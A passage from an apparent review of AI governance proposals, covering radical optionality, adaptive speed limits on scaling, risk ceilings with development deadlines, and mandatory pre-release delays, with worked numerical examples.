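Governments need the legal power to respond and people who understand the technology to use a trigger well. Winter and Bullock base a strategy they call "radical optionality" on this preparation. Governments would avoid heavy restrictions for now, while acquiring the information, staff and powers to regulate competently if they need to. Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which uses the idea to guide its research.

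The strategy rests on four assumptions:

- AI may bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The last assumption explains why governments should prepare now even if restrictions can wait. Under that assumption, Collingridge's worry about acting too late applies to the regulator itself.

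Winter and Bullock want developers to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to a federal agency. Independent auditors would check whether developers followed their policies, and the law would protect employees who reported serious dangers, even if their employer had done nothing illegal. Governments would hire more AI experts than they currently need, fund CAISI properly and set voluntary security standards for AI laboratories. Congress would leave state AI laws in place until it decided what should replace them.

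Most of this would place little burden on developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The "radical" part is public spending, which they would make almost unlimited. Given the stakes, they would fund a measure even if it had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for institutions that can monitor advanced AI and help policymakers judge whether changing risks require more safeguards.

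The strategy's main weakness is that it doesn't specify when to act. Governments are supposed to regulate once the need is clear, but people may disagree about when that is. Bullock (2026) concedes in a shorter article that he can't promise agreement on when advanced AI has made regulation a national security imperative. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, the US president dismissed the most serious fears about AI.

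Better information doesn't guarantee enough votes to pass a bill. Suppose reporting rules and expert staff raise the chance of clear evidence from 80 to 95 percent, but a bill still has only a 50 percent chance of passing. The chance of getting both the evidence and the law rises from 40 to about 48 percent, still below the 52 percent needed to justify waiting in the two-period example.

Congress could solve part of this problem by authorising an agency now to impose specific limits if certain events occur. Winter and Bullock mention conditional rules as a possible tool but don't propose specific triggers. They also deliberately leave out broad emergency powers, because a government might use them to punish companies or political opponents. That is a good reason for caution, but without such powers or a trigger, the government may still need a new statute in a crisis. Firms know that stricter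 rules are possible but have little basis for predicting when they would come or what they would require.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) work out more exactly how a rule should respond to evidence. They study a cap on how quickly a firm may develop a technology or expand its deployment. The cap can change as the regulator learns, unlike the fixed dates in Acemoglu and Lensman's proposal.

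In this model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and scaling it up increases the benefit or harm. The firm decides in each period how far to scale up, but can't scale back down. People learn both by using the technology and by waiting. The regulator sets the cap by working out how it would scale the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. The firm can follow that plan or scale up more slowly without paying anything, but it can't go faster.

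For example, a regulator might allow an AI system in up to 10 percent of hospitals this year and up to 30 percent next year, unless serious errors appear. A developer whose private tests revealed a flaw could stop at 2 percent of hospitals.

The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly how much the firm stands to gain or lose. In their first theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including any tax, has a better worst-case result than the cap across all the possibilities they consider. If the firm has no extra information, the regulator can't do better than follow its own plan. If the firm knows more, it may choose to scale up more slowly than the cap allows. Because the firm is keener than society to scale up, anything that persuades it to slow down is also a good reason for society to want a slowdown.

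A one-period example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose society gains 10 from a technology if it is safe and loses 20 if it is harmful, while the firm gains 10 or loses only 5. Society benefits on average if the chance of harm is below one-third, but the firm benefits on average if it is below two-thirds. A regulator who puts the chance at 25 percent allows full use. If the firm then privately discovers that the chance is 70 percent, it holds back, which spares society an expected loss of 11. If it discovers that the chance is 50 percent, it goes ahead, and society has an expected loss of 5.

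The cap can also be too strict. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at 40 percent allows no use, even if the firm knows the technology is safe. The theorem guarantees only that society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator ran the technology with its own information. A regulator who could estimate what firms know might find a policy that does better on average.

The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the regulator would never have reason to abandon the adaptive speed limit. Whatever the firm has done so far, no replacement would be at least as good in every case and better in some. The adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee for which that is true. The others include payments or charges that the regulator would later want to change.

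That is useful when firms doubt official deadlines after repeated postponements. However, the theorem assumes the regulator's goals stay the same. A new government that cares more about growth or less about safety could still abandon the cap.

The results also depend on assumptions about firms. A firm must gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from failure. Suppliers of implant materials gained less and suffered more, and a limit on how fast firms can move can't make such a firm move faster. The firm must also know at least as much as the regulator. This is usually plausible, but a regulator that hears from victims may learn about an incident before the developer finds it in its own records.

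Finally, the firm must be unable to exceed the cap. A regulator could fairly easily count the hospitals that use a system, but a secret training run would be much harder to detect.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap, who should decide and how to monitor it. They think the 2023 call for a pause in AI development looks premature in hindsight. The cap assures firms that they won't be penalised if they stay below today's limit, but a company planning a data centre also needs to predict the limit several years ahead. A regulator could help by publishing in advance how particular kinds of evidence would change the limit.

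### Promising limits on both risk and delay

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit danger directly. Outside assessors would estimate each leading developer's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1 percent a month. Developers could move quickly only while they had good evidence of safety.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) asks whether a regulator could combine such a ceiling with a limit on how far development falls behind schedule. Too long a delay might let a foreign rival take the lead. The answer depends on how much safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

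In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. More capable systems are more dangerous, but safety research makes every later system safer. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project. Development at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that time. The regulator can allow 12 months of delay, so development must finish within 30 months. Gan sets the risk ceiling at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

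Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the developer would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes into safety research, so the work needs at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months. But if safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. Satisfying both could be possible only if productivity were at least 57 percent of the assumed value.

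A real plan must also leave computing power for making AI more capable. Gan proposes that developers spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow their original 18-month development path. Computing power quadruples during the first year, so an eighth of the new total can do the work that originally needed half. Developers would put the rest into more safety research.

Both promises hold under this plan if research productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. The chance falls to 2 percent if research is as productive as Gan assumes. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and they get no services for the first 30 months. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was no lower than assumed, another version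 of the plan would reduce customers' loss to 4.1 percent over five years, but it would leave an 8 percent risk of catastrophe.

These figures are based on judgment. The AI Futures Project offered its estimates "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan calculated the productivity of safety research from another of the group's estimates, that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum safety work would take about six months instead of 17.2.

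Gan also assumes that developers obey the rule, that assessors can measure the danger, and that early safety research protects later systems. The AI Futures Project itself warns that companies would pressure assessors to call their systems safe.

Even a ceiling that everyone obeys may permit a lot of risk. Three companies that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan's plan is much safer because it keeps the danger well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk over the whole period would protect the public more directly.

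A risk ceiling also leaves firms unsure how long development will take. If safety research is half as productive as expected, a developer that slows down to stay under the ceiling finishes about 25 months late. At a quarter of the expected productivity, the delay is about 52 months. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research makes the schedule predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would operate for longer before development was complete.

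The AI Futures Project suggests phasing in a minimum share of computing power that developers must devote to safety research, starting at perhaps 5 percent and rising to 25 percent if the research produces useful results. Developers could plan around the first level while the regulator learned how productive the research was.

### Mandatory delays before release

Qi argues that a compulsory waiting period before release could make AI products worse. In Qi's model, two developers are improving competing products, and whoever releases first gets most of the market, so both release too early. In the main example, the first to release gets 70 percent of the market, and both release at 0.38 on the model's time scale, when quality is about 32 percent of its maximum. Waiting until 2.64, when quality would be about 93 percent, would be best for society.

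Suppose the government makes each developer announce that its product is finished and then wait before releasing it unchanged. Qi concludes that both developers would announce earlier by the full length of the delay. They would release on the same date as before, but their products would have spent less time in development. A delay of 0.19 would cut quality from about 32 to 17 percent.

However, this conclusion doesn't follow from the payoffs in the model. The delay postpones revenue equally for both developers, so it reduces the rewards for going first and second by the same proportion. Neither developer has a new reason to announce earlier. They should still finish at 0.38 and release at 0.57, with the same quality as before.

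The danger is more realistic when a rival doesn't have to wait. A developer facing a three-month review would have to freeze its product three months early to release on the same day as an exempt foreign competitor. Qi acknowledges that delays could improve quality if developers could keep working on their products while they waited. A regulator could therefore allow safety fixes during the review and retest the parts that changed.

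Qi prefers a minimum quality standard, because a developer can't meet it by announcing early. But Qi notes that a standard works like a delay if officials haven't finished defining it, as with the EU's late technical standards. The standard would also have to measure safety specifically, because although a better product is always safer in Qi's model, a more capable system in Gan's model is more dangerous until safety research catches up.
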